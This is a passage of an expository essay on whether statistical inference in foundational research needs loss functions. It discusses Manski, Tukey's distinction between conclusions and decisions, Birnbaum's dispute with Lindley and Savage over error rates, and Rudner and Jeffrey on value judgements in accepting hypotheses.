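That is plausible for a company that wants to use priming in a reading app, which would have to compare the time saved with the cost. But a psychologist might be testing a theory that predicts an effect of at least 10 milliseconds, and could judge from that prediction that 12 is enough to matter, without considering any consequences. Robert partly allows for this when he writes that the judgement implies "some sort of loss function or of prior information". His argument shows that the data alone cannot determine where to draw the line, but it does not apply to Rouder and colleagues, who advise researchers not to draw one.

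### Manski's case against conventional tests

Manski wants decision makers to stop relying on conventional tests, mainly because these tests control how often errors happen without accounting for how much harm each error does.

Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, gives the example of a cancer that is usually fatal. Patients live one year on average with the existing treatment. With a new treatment, the average is either a third of a year or five years, and doctors don't know which. A conventional test has a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly favouring the old one. Manski compares it with a test that reverses the two error rates.

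| | Conventional test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adopting the new treatment if it is worse | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of keeping the old treatment if the new one is better | 20% | 5% |
| Average loss if the new treatment is worse | 1/30 of a year | 2/15 of a year |
| Average loss if the new treatment is better | 4/5 of a year | 1/5 of a year |

A patient loses two thirds of a year of life to a false claim and four years to a missed effect, so k, the ratio of the first loss to the second, is 1/6. The conventional error rates would have suited a k of 4. Reversing them reduces the worst average loss from about ten months of life to about two and a half.

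The example is invented and its numbers are extreme, but Manski finds the same pattern in more ordinary trials. In one calculation, 145 patients receive each of two treatments, which either succeeds or fails for each patient. Depending on how good the treatments really are, a doctor who follows a conventional test can lose up to 5 percentage points of success on average, while one who chooses the treatment that did better in the trial can lose at most about 1 point.

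Manski also observes that research and decisions often happen in different institutions. Researchers publish their inferences, and decision makers see those reports but not the data. If the cancer researchers had reported only "not significant", the doctors could not have applied their own k of 1/6. They would have needed an estimate with its uncertainty, or a Bayes factor. Manski strongly advocates decision theory, but his point about institutions supports researchers who want to publish evidence and leave the decision to others.

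He also notes that researchers sometimes say they make inferences "in the service of science or knowledge", but writes that he does not attempt to interpret this motivation. His case for replacing tests is therefore limited to treatments, policies and predictions, and the priming laboratory could accept all of it without changing how it does foundational research.

Manski has also complained that econometrics never embraced statistical decision theory. Armstrong and colleagues think this kind of complaint conflates two claims. The first is that common methods have no basis in decision theory. They reject this because Wald's theory covers tests and estimates, and can also account for preanalysis plans, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they have the data. The second is that the methods have such a basis but an unsatisfactory one. They take no strong position on this claim.

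The cancer example supports only the claim that the basis is unsatisfactory. The conventional test can be derived from a loss function, but that loss function poorly describes what matters to the patients. Wald's theory can describe many research practices, but this does not settle whether researchers should think of them as decisions.

### Hypotheses that depend on losses

So far, the losses have determined the threshold for choosing between two given hypotheses. Schwaferts and Augustin (2021), in *Practical Relevance*, argue that losses are sometimes needed even to specify the hypotheses.

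They start with a familiar complaint about significance tests, which is that a large enough study can detect an effect too small to matter. As in the aspirin case, which effects matter depends on the two actions being compared: a0, which is better if there is no effect, and the alternative, a1. Writing L(θ, a) for the loss from action a when the true effect is θ, they call an effect practically relevant exactly when

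L(θ, a1) < L(θ, a0)

All other effects are negligible and make up H0, while the practically relevant effects make up H1.

Schwaferts and Augustin's example is a bet on ten flips of a coin. Player B wins if there are four, five or six heads, and player A wins otherwise. B can test the coin beforehand and must decide whether to accuse A of cheating. For the losses they assume, an accusation is the better action when the probability of heads is more than 0.106 away from one half. H0 is therefore the hypothesis that the probability of heads is between 0.394 and 0.606. A coin at the edge of that range is clearly biased and reduces B's chance of winning from about 66% to 55%, but the bias is too small to justify an accusation. If a false accusation had worse consequences, the range would be wider.

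The same reasoning applies to Bayes factors. Suppose a priming study estimates an effect of 10 milliseconds with a standard error of 2, and two companies are considering adding priming to their reading apps. The change is worthwhile for the first company if it saves readers more than 5 milliseconds per word, and for the second if it saves more than 15. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors above the first company's threshold and 2.5 below the second's, so the data favour H1 for the first company and H0 for the second. A Bayes factor comparing "no effect" with "some effect" would be the same for both companies and would strongly favour an effect. Schwaferts concludes that a Bayes factor can be practically relevant only in relation to a decision problem.

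To define the hypotheses, a researcher only has to know which action is better for each possible effect, not by how much. The size of the losses matters only when the researcher chooses an action, and even then Schwaferts and Augustin would accept a range of values for k instead of a single number.

Schwaferts and Augustin limit their conclusion to researchers who want practically relevant results. They acknowledge that a decision problem may be hard to find in foundational work, that attempts to supply one tend to produce artificial losses, and that an H0 of exactly zero can be reasonable there. They also cite Rouder and colleagues for the view that it may be better not to decide in such cases.

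A psychologist who wants to know whether priming happens at all can therefore accept the definition and keep an H0 of exactly zero. A critic could object only by adding that research must be practically relevant to be worth doing. Berger and Wolpert come close to this when they say that an inference must be used to have any value, but a result can be useful later without being tied to a particular use today. Years from now, one of the app companies could take the estimate and standard error from the psychologist's paper and set its own boundary at 5 or 15 milliseconds.

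## The case for drawing conclusions without weighing consequences

A psychologist who publishes an estimate and its standard error lets the app companies set their own thresholds. But many psychologists also want to write that priming exists. The American statistician John Tukey thought they could do so without a loss function.

### Tukey on decisions and conclusions

Tukey made his case in a 1955 dinner talk and published it in 1960. Lakens (2022) recounts in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* that Tukey worried decision theorists were trying to take over all of statistics. He wanted a "conclusion theory" to exist alongside decision theory, not to replace it.

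For Tukey, making a decision means choosing to "act for the present as if" something were true, which can be sensible even when the truth is very uncertain. He mentions a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A gambler who bets a dollar on heads at even money gains 20 cents on average and should take the bet, but should not conclude that the next toss will be heads. People can even act on two incompatible assumptions at once. Lakens gives the example of someone who buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also takes out life insurance in case they die tomorrow.

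A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept into what Tukey called "the body of knowledge", as opposed to "the guidebook of advice for immediate action" (quoted in Tufanaru 2017, *Conclusions versus Decisions in Quantitative Research*). Scientists keep a conclusion until there is unusually strong evidence against it, and they judge it by its truth and its long-run effects, not by the consequences of a particular action.

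Conclusions therefore require low error rates, while decisions require only a favourable expected gain. Lakens describes a researcher who runs one study with an 80% chance of detecting the smallest effect of interest, finds nothing significant and drops the idea. The risk of abandoning a real effect is up to 20%, which a researcher with plenty of other ideas may accept, but which is too high for telling the rest of the field that there is no effect.

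Conclusions are also meant to last longer than decisions. Suppose the priming laboratory has posterior odds of 24 to 1, a 96% probability of an effect. With k = 19, it declares the effect. A replication then gives a Bayes factor of 1/4, which reduces the odds to 6 to 1 and the probability to 86%. Under the decision rule, the laboratory should now stop declaring the effect. Under Tukey's definition, the conclusion stands, because evidence of 4 to 1 against the effect is not unusually strong.

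Dacey (1978), in *A Theory of Conclusions*, turned this idea into a formal theory with one rule for accepting conclusions and another for removing them. The theory has a strong conservative bias, as Tukey wanted. Dacey also found that the acceptance rule is a limiting case of a decision-theoretic one. Similarly, a scientist who accepts any hypothesis with a probability above 95% makes the same choices as one who uses the simple rule with k = 19. So conclusions differ from decisions most clearly in how scientists treat them after accepting them.

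### Conclusions in a decentralized science

Tukey's main reason for wanting conclusions was sociological. He described science as one of the most decentralized of human affairs, in which each scientist puts evidence before all the others and a consensus gradually develops. A scientist gains little from learning that a colleague with different evidence, in a different situation, decided to act as if something were true, and much more from learning that the colleague established it with high confidence.

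Scientists can no longer more or less meet in one room and agree on what to do, as they could in the early decades of the Royal Society of London. Tukey listed four kinds of difficulty in replacing scientists' conclusions with decisions, ranging from communication to mathematics. He thought any one of them would prevent the change for a long time, and that making it would mean having to "rearrange and replan the entire fabric of science".

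This is a good argument against circulating decisions, but Rouder and colleagues could accept all of it and still prefer to circulate Bayes factors. Before Lakens read Tukey's paper, he had already given a reason for wanting verdicts as well. In a 2021 paper, he, Duygu Uygun Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç argue that yes/no claims give a scientific community statements that its members can test and contest.

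Suppose one laboratory reports a Bayes factor of 6 for priming and another reports 1/2. Both reports can be correct. But if the first laboratory claims that priming speeds up responses, the second can dispute the claim, and both have a reason to find out what differed between their experiments. Uygun Tunç, Tunç and Lakens concede that scientists might rely less on such claims if they agreed on their questions and methods and coordinated their work.

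Their argument gives researchers a reason to make claims, but not a standard for when to make them. A claim based on a Bayes factor of 2 is just as open to challenge as one based on a Bayes factor of 200. If laboratories made claims whenever the Bayes factor reached 2, other researchers would spend much of their time refuting false ones. Anyone who raises the standard to prevent this is considering a consequence of error.

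### Where the line blurs

The political scientist Justin Esarey liked Tukey's distinction as a description but found it hard to apply. In *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving* (2013), he points out that Tukey associated significance tests with conclusions and Neyman-Pearson tests with decisions, although in practice the two are mathematically identical. Neyman did not distinguish between them either, and in a paper that Mayo excerpts, he uses "test of a statistical hypothesis" and "test of significance" interchangeably.

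Tukey knew that decisions and conclusions could be hard to separate. Statisticians have to choose procedures for reaching conclusions, and he asked whether that choice is itself a decision or a conclusion.

Esarey proposes defining a conclusion as a hypothesis that an overwhelming majority of scientists would choose to accept on the available evidence. A Bayes factor of 25 in favor of priming would exceed the thresholds of both the colleague (2) and the textbook author (18). If nearly everyone else in the field also had a threshold below 25, the hypothesis that the effect exists would count as a conclusion.

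The definition is clear, and researchers could apply it without agreeing on a single k. But it treats a conclusion as a decision that nearly everyone would make, so losses still matter because they affect the range of thresholds in the field. Esarey recognizes that Tukey might object, since Tukey defined conclusions by certainty, not unanimity.

The mathematical statistician Jack Kiefer thought the distinction depended on ending the account of an investigation too early. *The Foundations of Statistics Are There Any?* (Kiefer, 1977) compares a scientist whose messy data support only a tentative statement with one who verifies the law of gravity for rocks thrown near the ground. Both want to discover something true that others can build on. The tentative statement is one stage of a longer investigation, and somebody must use it to choose the next experiment.

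Lakens has the same difficulty in practice. He would prefer to build only on conclusions, but he usually has to decide that an earlier finding is worth building on. Kiefer admits that formal decision theory may be useless to the scientist with messy data, who can't list the possible decisions in advance.

The statistician and geneticist Cedric Smith made a more direct challenge, denying that people accept statements regardless of the stakes. *The Analogy between Decision and Inference* (Smith, 1977) describes a bus stop where buses to London Airport should leave every few minutes and take an hour. Smith takes the service for granted when he is going shopping, but allows at least an extra hour when he is taking a friend to catch a plane.

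Tukey's defenders can fairly reply that the bus company can print the same timetable for shoppers and air travellers, and each passenger can decide how much time to allow. A conclusion would be like an entry in the timetable. But the example doesn't show how reliable a service must be before the company lists it.

### Spanos on losses and the true value

The econometrician Aris Spanos gives a more technical reason for keeping losses out of inference. In *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2016), he argues that researchers want to learn the true value of a quantity, meaning the value that generated their data. A loss function depends on information other than the data, and it can change the answer even when the data and the true value stay the same.

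For example, suppose that after an experiment the priming effect has a 40% probability of being zero, a 30% probability of being 10 milliseconds and a 30% probability of being 40 milliseconds. By the standard results that Spanos lists, the best single estimate depends on the loss function:

| Loss from an estimate | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| Square of the error | 15 ms (the mean) |
| Size of the error | 10 ms (the median) |
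| Same loss for any error | 0 ms (the most probable value) |

A psychologist who asks how large an effect is can reasonably be annoyed to get three answers, and some Bayesians would sympathize. Lindley (1977), in *The Distinction between Inference and Decision*, holds that an inference is complete once it gives the probabilities, which don't depend on losses. He treats the mean and the median as only ways of describing those probabilities. Lindley and Spanos agree that inference doesn't need a loss function, though Spanos would also leave out the prior probabilities.

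Spanos also complains that decision theorists judge a procedure by its performance at every possible true value, when only the actual one matters. They call an estimator admissible if no rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Spanos compares the average of a sample with a "crystal ball" that estimates 7,405,926 whatever the data. With 100 observations and a standard deviation of 1, the average has a mean squared error of 0.01. The crystal ball does better only if the true value lies within 0.1 of 7,405,926, but that is enough to make it admissible under squared-error loss.

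The example shows that admissibility is a very weak requirement. It doesn't show that decision theory would lead anyone to use the crystal ball, since, as Kiefer points out, a statistician still has to choose among the admissible procedures. Spanos can't avoid considering many possible values either. A 95% confidence interval is useful because it has a 95% chance of covering the true value whatever that value is.

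Spanos's complaint about outside information is harder to dismiss. He prefers the error probabilities alpha and beta to losses because they describe the testing procedure. But the data do not determine how to trade alpha off against beta, and Birnbaum, Lindley and Savage disagreed about what choosing that trade-off involves.

### Birnbaum's two readings of "reject"

In Birnbaum's example, the lamp manufacturer considers a batch with 4% defective lamps good and one with 10% bad. One rule is to test 25 lamps and market the batch if fewer than three are defective. For large batches, this rule withholds about 8% of the good ones and markets about 54% of the bad ones. If the manufacturer instead requires fewer than two defective lamps, the figures become 26% and 27%. Which rule is better depends on how serious each mistake is.

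Placing a batch on the market is an action, so "decision" has its ordinary meaning here. Birnbaum calls this the behavioural interpretation.

Birnbaum contrasts the lamp manufacturer with a geneticist who studies whether two genes lie on the same chromosome. The geneticist finds strong evidence of linkage, "rejects" H0, the hypothesis that the genes are not linked, and publishes the result. Neither the geneticist nor any colleague thinks that this is like shipping lamps. "Reject" here expresses a judgement that the data give appreciable but limited support to linkage, and later studies could reverse it. Birnbaum calls this the evidential interpretation.

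The manufacturer decides *to* do something, while the geneticist decides *that* something is true or well supported. Birnbaum rejects the view that deciding that genes are linked simply means deciding to act as if they were. He points out that both kinds of decision can arise from the same data. For example, parents might use the linkage result in genetic counselling when deciding whether to have another child. Their decision depends on their hopes and fears, but the published claim about the chromosome does not.

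On the evidential reading, a verdict means little without its error rates. Birnbaum regards a rejection of H0 as very strong evidence against it when the test's alpha is 0.01 and its beta is 0.2. If both rates were 0.5, the verdict would be worthless, because a coin toss would have the same error rates. Following Tukey, he adds that a scientific conclusion must also rest on an adequate statistical model and fit with what scientists already know.

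Pearson seems to have shared this view. In notes he wrote for Birnbaum in 1974, he said that his outlook in the 1920s and 1930s had been evidential, and that people had since concentrated on behavioural interpretations, often to an absurd extent.

### The Lindley-Savage argument

Lindley and Savage argued that anyone who chooses consistently among tests already behaves like a Bayesian with a loss function. Birnbaum set out their informal argument as a proof.

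Each test is a point (alpha, beta) on a square, where alpha and beta are its two error rates. A perfect test would be at (0, 0). One test is better than another if one of its error rates is lower and the other is no higher. Tests are hard to compare when one has a lower alpha and the other a lower beta.

The proof assumes that the researcher is indifferent between at least two different tests. Birnbaum finds this hard to deny. Everyone prefers (0, 0) to (0, 0.1), and (0, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1). If we gradually change a test from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), the researcher must at some point stop preferring it to (0, 0.1). It would be strange if the preference reversed there without passing through indifference.

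The proof also assumes that mixing preserves indifference. Suppose the researcher is indifferent between tests P and P′. Then, for any test R, the researcher must also be indifferent between a random choice of P or R and a random choice of P′ or R with the same probabilities.

The rest is geometry:

1. The error rates of a mixture are the weighted averages of the error rates of its parts, so a mixture of two tests lies on the straight line between them.
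2. If R is P itself, mixing P with R just gives P. The researcher must therefore be indifferent between P and every mixture of P and P′, which means that indifference curves are straight.
3. Mixing P and P′ with any other R moves both points the same fraction of the way towards R. The line between the new points is parallel to the old one, and the researcher must be indifferent along it too.
4. Since R can be anywhere, parallel lines of this kind fill the whole square.

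Each line has the equation w × alpha + beta = constant, where w is the same for all of them. The researcher prefers lines with smaller constants and so chooses the test that minimizes

w × alpha + beta

A Bayesian minimizes a test's average loss. Dividing the formula for that average by the missed-effect loss and the prior probability of H1 gives the same expression, with

w = k / prior odds

This is also the Bayes factor above which the Bayesian would declare H1.

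Birnbaum considers a problem in which the best available tests include those with error probabilities (alpha, beta) of (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01). The table gives w × alpha + beta for three values of the weight w.

| Test | w = 5 | w = 1 | w = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.052 |
| (0.02, 0.02) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| (0.05, 0.01) | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.020 |

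Of these tests, (0.01, 0.05) is best when w is above 3, (0.02, 0.02) when w is between 1/3 and 3, and (0.05, 0.01) when w is below 1/3. With even prior odds, w equals k, so a geneticist who picks (0.01, 0.05) acts as if a false claim were at least three times as bad as a missed effect.

The argument is strongest against researchers who always use the same alpha. Suppose a laboratory runs one-sided tests with alpha at 0.05. In a small study, this gives a beta of 0.20, whereas an alpha of 0.10 would have given a beta of 0.11. Choosing 0.05 makes sense only if w is at least about 1.7. In a study of the same effect with 3.6 times as many participants, an alpha of 0.05 gives a beta of 0.001, whereas an alpha of 0.01 would have given a beta of 0.008. Here, choosing 0.05 makes sense only if w is at most about 0.18. If neither the losses nor the prior odds have changed, no value of w fits both choices.

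Savage told users of classical tests that this made each of them "a Bayesian, whether you thought you wanted to be or not". But a consistent set of choices determines only w, and different combinations of losses and prior probabilities can give the same w. A geneticist with w = 4 might think a false claim four times as bad as a missed effect and give linkage even odds, or might think the two errors equally bad and give odds of 4 to 1 against linkage. Birnbaum adds that a geneticist might use neither losses nor prior probabilities and still choose as if w were 4.

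### Birnbaum's counterexample

Birnbaum accepts the proof but rejects the assumption about mixing, at least for scientific evidence. He imagines a study of the genes that control certain immune reactions. Geneticists have strong but inconclusive evidence for the location of every gene except one, and they want to know whether that gene is on chromosome 1 or chromosome 2.

In this study he would be indifferent between a (0.1, 0) test and a (0, 0.1) test, but would prefer a (0.05, 0.05) test to either. The (0.05, 0.05) test is sure to give him what he regards as strong evidence one way or the other, whereas the (0.1, 0) test might give him only weak evidence. He wants to complete the chromosome map on "a basis of consistently strong evidence".

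These preferences break the Lindley-Savage rule. Indifference between (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) implies w = 1, so all three tests have the same total of 0.1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) also gives error rates of (0.05, 0.05). If mixing preserves indifference, he can't prefer the plain (0.05, 0.05) test to either of the others.

Birnbaum would also break the rule if geneticists already knew the other locations conclusively. He would then reverse his preference and favor either (0.1, 0) or (0, 0.1) over (0.05, 0.05), because each of the first two offers a chance of completing the map with conclusive evidence.

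### Does the mixture give the same evidence?

Whether Birnbaum is right depends on whether tossing a coin to choose between a (0.1, 0) test and a (0, 0.1) test gives the same evidence as a single (0.05, 0.05) test. Bayes factors make the comparison easier. The table shows the evidence available to someone who learns the verdict but not the detailed data.

| Procedure | H1 declared | H1 not declared |
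|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 10 to 1 for H1 | conclusive for H0 |
| (0, 0.1) | conclusive for H1 | 10 to 1 for H0 |
| Plain (0.05, 0.05) | 19 to 1 for H1 | 19 to 1 for H0 |
| Coin toss, result unknown | 19 to 1 for H1 | 19 to 1 for H0 |
| Coin toss, result known | 10 to 1 or conclusive for H1 | 10 to 1 or conclusive for H0 |

The mixture and the plain test give the same evidence unless the geneticist knows how the coin landed. Birnbaum similarly explained that the mixture's error rates don't depend on which test produced the verdict.

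Smith's companion paper illustrates this with an invented university. In corridor A, a left turn leads only to the women's common room, so anyone who turns left is a woman, but someone who turns right could be a man or a woman. In corridor B, a right turn leads only to the men's common room. An observer who tosses a coin to choose a corridor loses information by reporting only "left" or "right", but loses none if the report also names the corridor. Smith concludes that Birnbaum's example is no great obstacle to mixing and shows only that the strength of the evidence depends on more than alpha and beta.

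In *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, the philosopher Henry Kyburg (1977) discusses the case in which Birnbaum prefers a chance of conclusive evidence. He agrees that a researcher who tosses a coin to choose a test loses nothing by doing so if they know which test it selected. He finds it hard to see what scientific point there could be in hiding the result of the toss.

Kyburg also describes a case with a different source of randomness. A biologist has one insect that can breed only once. Breeding it with strain A or strain B gives tests with error rates like (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The biologist can get error rates of (0.05, 0.05) by tossing a coin to choose between A and B, putting the insect in a dark bottle with a mate from each strain, or using a strain C that gives those rates by itself. Kyburg would usually choose A or B, but can imagine circumstances in which C or the bottle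 would be better.

Birnbaum concludes from such examples that scientific uses of statistics can't be reduced to decisions, even if one assigns a value to accepting truths and avoiding errors, as the philosopher Isaac Levi had proposed. Birnbaum's preferences violate the mixing rule, which expected values always obey.

However, Kyburg's argument attaches the losses to false rejections, and Birnbaum's preferences concern the strength of the evidence. Suppose the geneticist begins with even odds and cares only about obtaining evidence of at least 15 to 1 for whichever hypothesis is true. Or suppose that only conclusive evidence will do. The chances of success are:

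| Procedure | At least 15 to 1 for the truth | Conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 45% | 45% |
| (0, 0.1) | 45% | 45% |
| Coin toss, result known | 45% | 45% |
| Plain (0.05, 0.05) | 95% | 0% |

The geneticist with the first aim should prefer the plain test, and the geneticist with the second should avoid it, which matches Birnbaum's two patterns. Both geneticists maximize an expected value, and both are indifferent between the (0.1, 0) test and a coin toss whose result they know. Birnbaum's examples therefore refute the idea that a test's scientific value depends only on alpha and beta, but they are compatible with expected utility. The geneticists still have to say what kind of evidence they want, but they can do so without considering how anyone will use it.

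### The trouble with reporting only error rates

Lindley's reply to Birnbaum was that error rates are a poor way to express evidence in the first place. He gives an experiment with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under H0 | Probability under H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

Declaring H1 after a 1 or a 2 gives a (0.1, 0) test, and declaring it only after a 2 gives a (0, 0.1) test. To get (0.05, 0.05), the researcher must toss a coin when the outcome is 1. Lindley was surprised that Birnbaum would prefer evidence that depends on an irrelevant coin. Anyone who sees the outcome knows that 0 and 2 are conclusive and that 1 is no evidence, whether or not a coin is tossed.

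Birnbaum could avoid this result by counting how the coin landed as part of the evidence. But he would then have to admit that a verdict with its two error rates does not fully express the evidence.

In Lindley's other example, which involves no coin, a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under H0, and anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9 under H1. Declaring H1 when the measurement exceeds 0.95 gives error rates of (0.05, 0.05). A measurement of 0.99 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it is no evidence for either. Birnbaum's report would nevertheless be the same as for a measurement of 1.01, which is conclusive because it is impossible under H0.

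In *'Decisions' as Statistical Evidence and Birnbaum's 'Confidence Concept'* (1977), the statistician John Pratt found a similar problem in one of Birnbaum's examples. Birnbaum regards a rejection of H0 by a (0.06, 0.08) test as strong evidence. Pratt considers bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 under H0 or 2.96 under H1. The test rejects H0 for any observation above 1.555. An observation just above 1.555 is nearly halfway between the two means, and the likelihood ratio in favor of H1 is only 1.25.

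These objections do not restore the Lindley-Savage argument. By 1977, Lindley himself agreed with Smith that the argument was irrelevant, because it assumes that error rates are the right things to compare. He preferred to start from general axioms of consistent choice.

### What Birnbaum concedes

Birnbaum admits that his concept of evidence has no precise theory behind it, and he isn't sure that anyone could supply one. He also admits that a geneticist can't use the concept to choose among (0.01, 0.05), (0.02, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.01), although anyone who runs a test in genetics has to make that choice.

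Birnbaum suggests that researchers could make the choice less stark by allowing a third verdict. The geneticist reports strong evidence for H1 if the (0.01, 0.05) test rejects H0, strong evidence for H0 if the (0.05, 0.01) test does not reject it, and weak or neutral evidence otherwise. Whichever hypothesis is true, the report then has a 95% chance of strongly supporting it, a 4% chance of being neutral and a 1% chance of strongly supporting the other. But Birnbaum points out that the geneticist could add a (0.02, 0.02) test and have four verdicts, and his concept gives no reason to prefer three to four. He grants that Bayesian and likelihood methods are more elegant here, because they let researchers interpret every value of the likelihood ratio directly. He and others who share his view still prefer error rates because they give researchers control over mistakes.

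Pratt thought these concessions weakened the case for ordinary testing more than Birnbaum acknowledged. Neyman and Pearson had justified their tests as rules for choosing between actions. Scientists who say they are not choosing actions escape the Lindley-Savage argument, but they also lose much of that justification. Pratt asked why the probability of "rejection" should matter so much to people who are "not really rejecting anything".

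Tukey would have answered that scientists do reject hypotheses, in the sense that they stop treating them as serious possibilities. Low error rates are valuable for that purpose because they limit how many false statements enter the body of knowledge. But they don't determine how many false statements scientists should tolerate to avoid missing true ones. A geneticist who wants a conclusion must still choose between error rates of (0.01, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.01).

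## Does foundational research contain a decision problem?

A geneticist choosing between two tests must judge which mistake matters more. The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that every scientist who accepts a hypothesis makes this kind of judgement. If he was right, foundational research contains a decision problem even when nobody has a use for the results.

### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues in four steps:

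1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work as scientists.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense".

He concludes that scientists make value judgements as scientists, not only as parents or citizens. Philosophers now call the risk of error in accepting a claim "inductive risk".

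Rudner illustrates the fourth step by comparing two claims that a factory might test, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would want much stronger evidence for the claim about the drug, because the loss ratio k is much larger. The statistical version of this step is older. Spanos quotes Wald's 1939 remark that the best test depends only on how one weights the errors.

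Other philosophers had argued that scientists make value judgements when they choose what to study. Rudner found this too weak, because a critic can reply that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work and is not part of it. He concentrated instead on the acceptance of hypotheses, where that reply is harder to make.

But in Rudner's examples someone is about to act. Besides the drug and the buckles, he mentions the Manhattan Project scientists, who had to be confident that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He says the point is general because every scientific inference is ultimately statistical, going from a sample to a population. A study of gene linkage and a test of belt buckles both involve such an inference, but it doesn't follow that a mistake about linkage leads to a definite loss.

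### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first step. He agrees that anyone who accepts a hypothesis ought to consider the consequences, but argues that a scientist can't do this properly on behalf of everyone who might use the hypothesis. He concludes that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and accept none of them.

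His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose its probability is 99%, and k is 20 for a vet protecting a monkey and 1,000 for a doctor protecting a child. The odds of 99 to 1 exceed the vet's k but not the doctor's, so the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor should not. A scientist would therefore mislead the doctor by accepting the hypothesis and the vet by rejecting it.

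Jeffrey argues that the doctor's standard would be wrong for all the less demanding uses, so the scientist should not adopt it for everyone, even though that might seem safer. If the vet's loss from withholding a good vaccine is 1, the expected loss is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 for using this batch and 0.99 for withholding it, so the vet would do considerably worse by following the doctor's standard.

The difficulty is greater for scientific laws, which people use in many different choices. Jeffrey considers it meaningless to speak of *the* cost of wrongly accepting a law. His objection goes further than Fisher's complaint that nobody can foresee the costs of a scientific mistake, because even someone who could foresee every use of a law would find a different k for each.

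Jeffrey admits that his own view has great difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of the probability of hypotheses, and it would be hard to put into practice. It also bears little resemblance to ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

### Is stating a probability also an acceptance?

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability of a hypothesis is p has accepted the further hypothesis that its probability is p. Accepting that further hypothesis also requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough.

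Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. Taken literally, this seems to start a regress, in which the scientist has to give a probability for each probability. In practice researchers stop and write down a number, and Rudner is right that they accept something when they do. A priming laboratory that reports a Bayes factor of 6 has accepted that its timer worked, that its assistants recorded the responses correctly and that its statistical model is good enough.

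However, the laboratory has not accepted that priming exists, and the cost of its possible mistakes is different. Suppose the correct Bayes factor was 5. Among readers with even prior odds, the error changes the decisions only of those whose k lies between 5 and 6. The colleague who needed a Bayes factor above 2 and the textbook author who needed one above 18 would do the same thing either way. The laboratory can therefore judge whether its number is accurate enough for most readers without deciding how bad it would be to believe in priming falsely. (Statisticians also have loss functions for reported probabilities, called scoring rules, which don't require anyone to say what the hypothesis is for.)

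Rudner's answer has more force when researchers have to discard data before they calculate anything. *Higgs Boson*, a digest of comments that the statistician Tony O'Hagan collected from statisticians and physicists in 2012, describes the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The collider produces 40 million events a second, and computers immediately discard all but about 100 of them as uninteresting. Physicists can't publish probabilities based on the discarded events. They have to accept that the filter is good enough, knowing that a bad one could lose the particle they are looking for.

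So Jeffrey's division of labour can't be complete. But it still holds for the hypothesis the experiment is about, which is the one the disputed loss function applies to.

### Why there may be no decision problem

In foundational research, H0 and H1 supply the states of the world for a decision problem, but the actions and losses are often missing.

The priming laboratory has no list of actions that depend on whether priming exists, and Cox doubted that anyone could draw up such a list before working out which statements were worth making. The laboratory can't base the list on future uses of its research, because it doesn't know them. It is also unclear whose losses should count. A large physics paper can have thousands of authors, and one physicist told O'Hagan that most of them find personal Bayesianism "decidedly uncongenial" for such a publication. The authors would have to agree on a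 prior probability, and also on a loss function if they used one.

Borrowing a loss function from a practical use can make matters worse, because it may assign no loss to missing a scientifically important effect. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was moving about 43 seconds of arc (roughly 1/84 of a degree) per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. No navigator would have changed course because of this discrepancy. If an effect counts as relevant only when it changes which practical action is better, the discrepancy belonged under H0, and the loss from missing it was zero. Yet it was a serious problem for Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for it.

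A priming effect of 1 millisecond could be important in the same way if one theory of reading predicted it and another ruled it out. A psychologist comparing these theories would be testing the wrong hypothesis if they set the boundary between H0 and H1 at 5 milliseconds, the threshold that suited an app company.

Some philosophers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the lack of a list of actions. *Pragmatic warrant for frequentist statistical practice* (Staley, 2016) quotes C. West Churchman's 1948 claim that people who can't say what they intend to do after accepting a hypothesis can't state the hypothesis adequately. The claim is too strong if "do" refers to practical uses, because the astronomers stated the problem with Mercury very precisely. It is more plausible if "do" includes their next steps as astronomers.

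### The decisions that researchers do make

Researchers make many decisions during foundational work. The table lists four of them, using H1 for the claim that priming exists.

| Decision | When it is a mistake | Does this depend on whether H1 is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the evidence | The report is inaccurate or of no interest | No |
| Stop collecting data | More data would have been worth their cost | Only indirectly |
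| Pursue a line of work | The effort teaches nobody anything | Sometimes |
| Treat the effect as established | Later work relies on an effect that doesn't exist | Yes |

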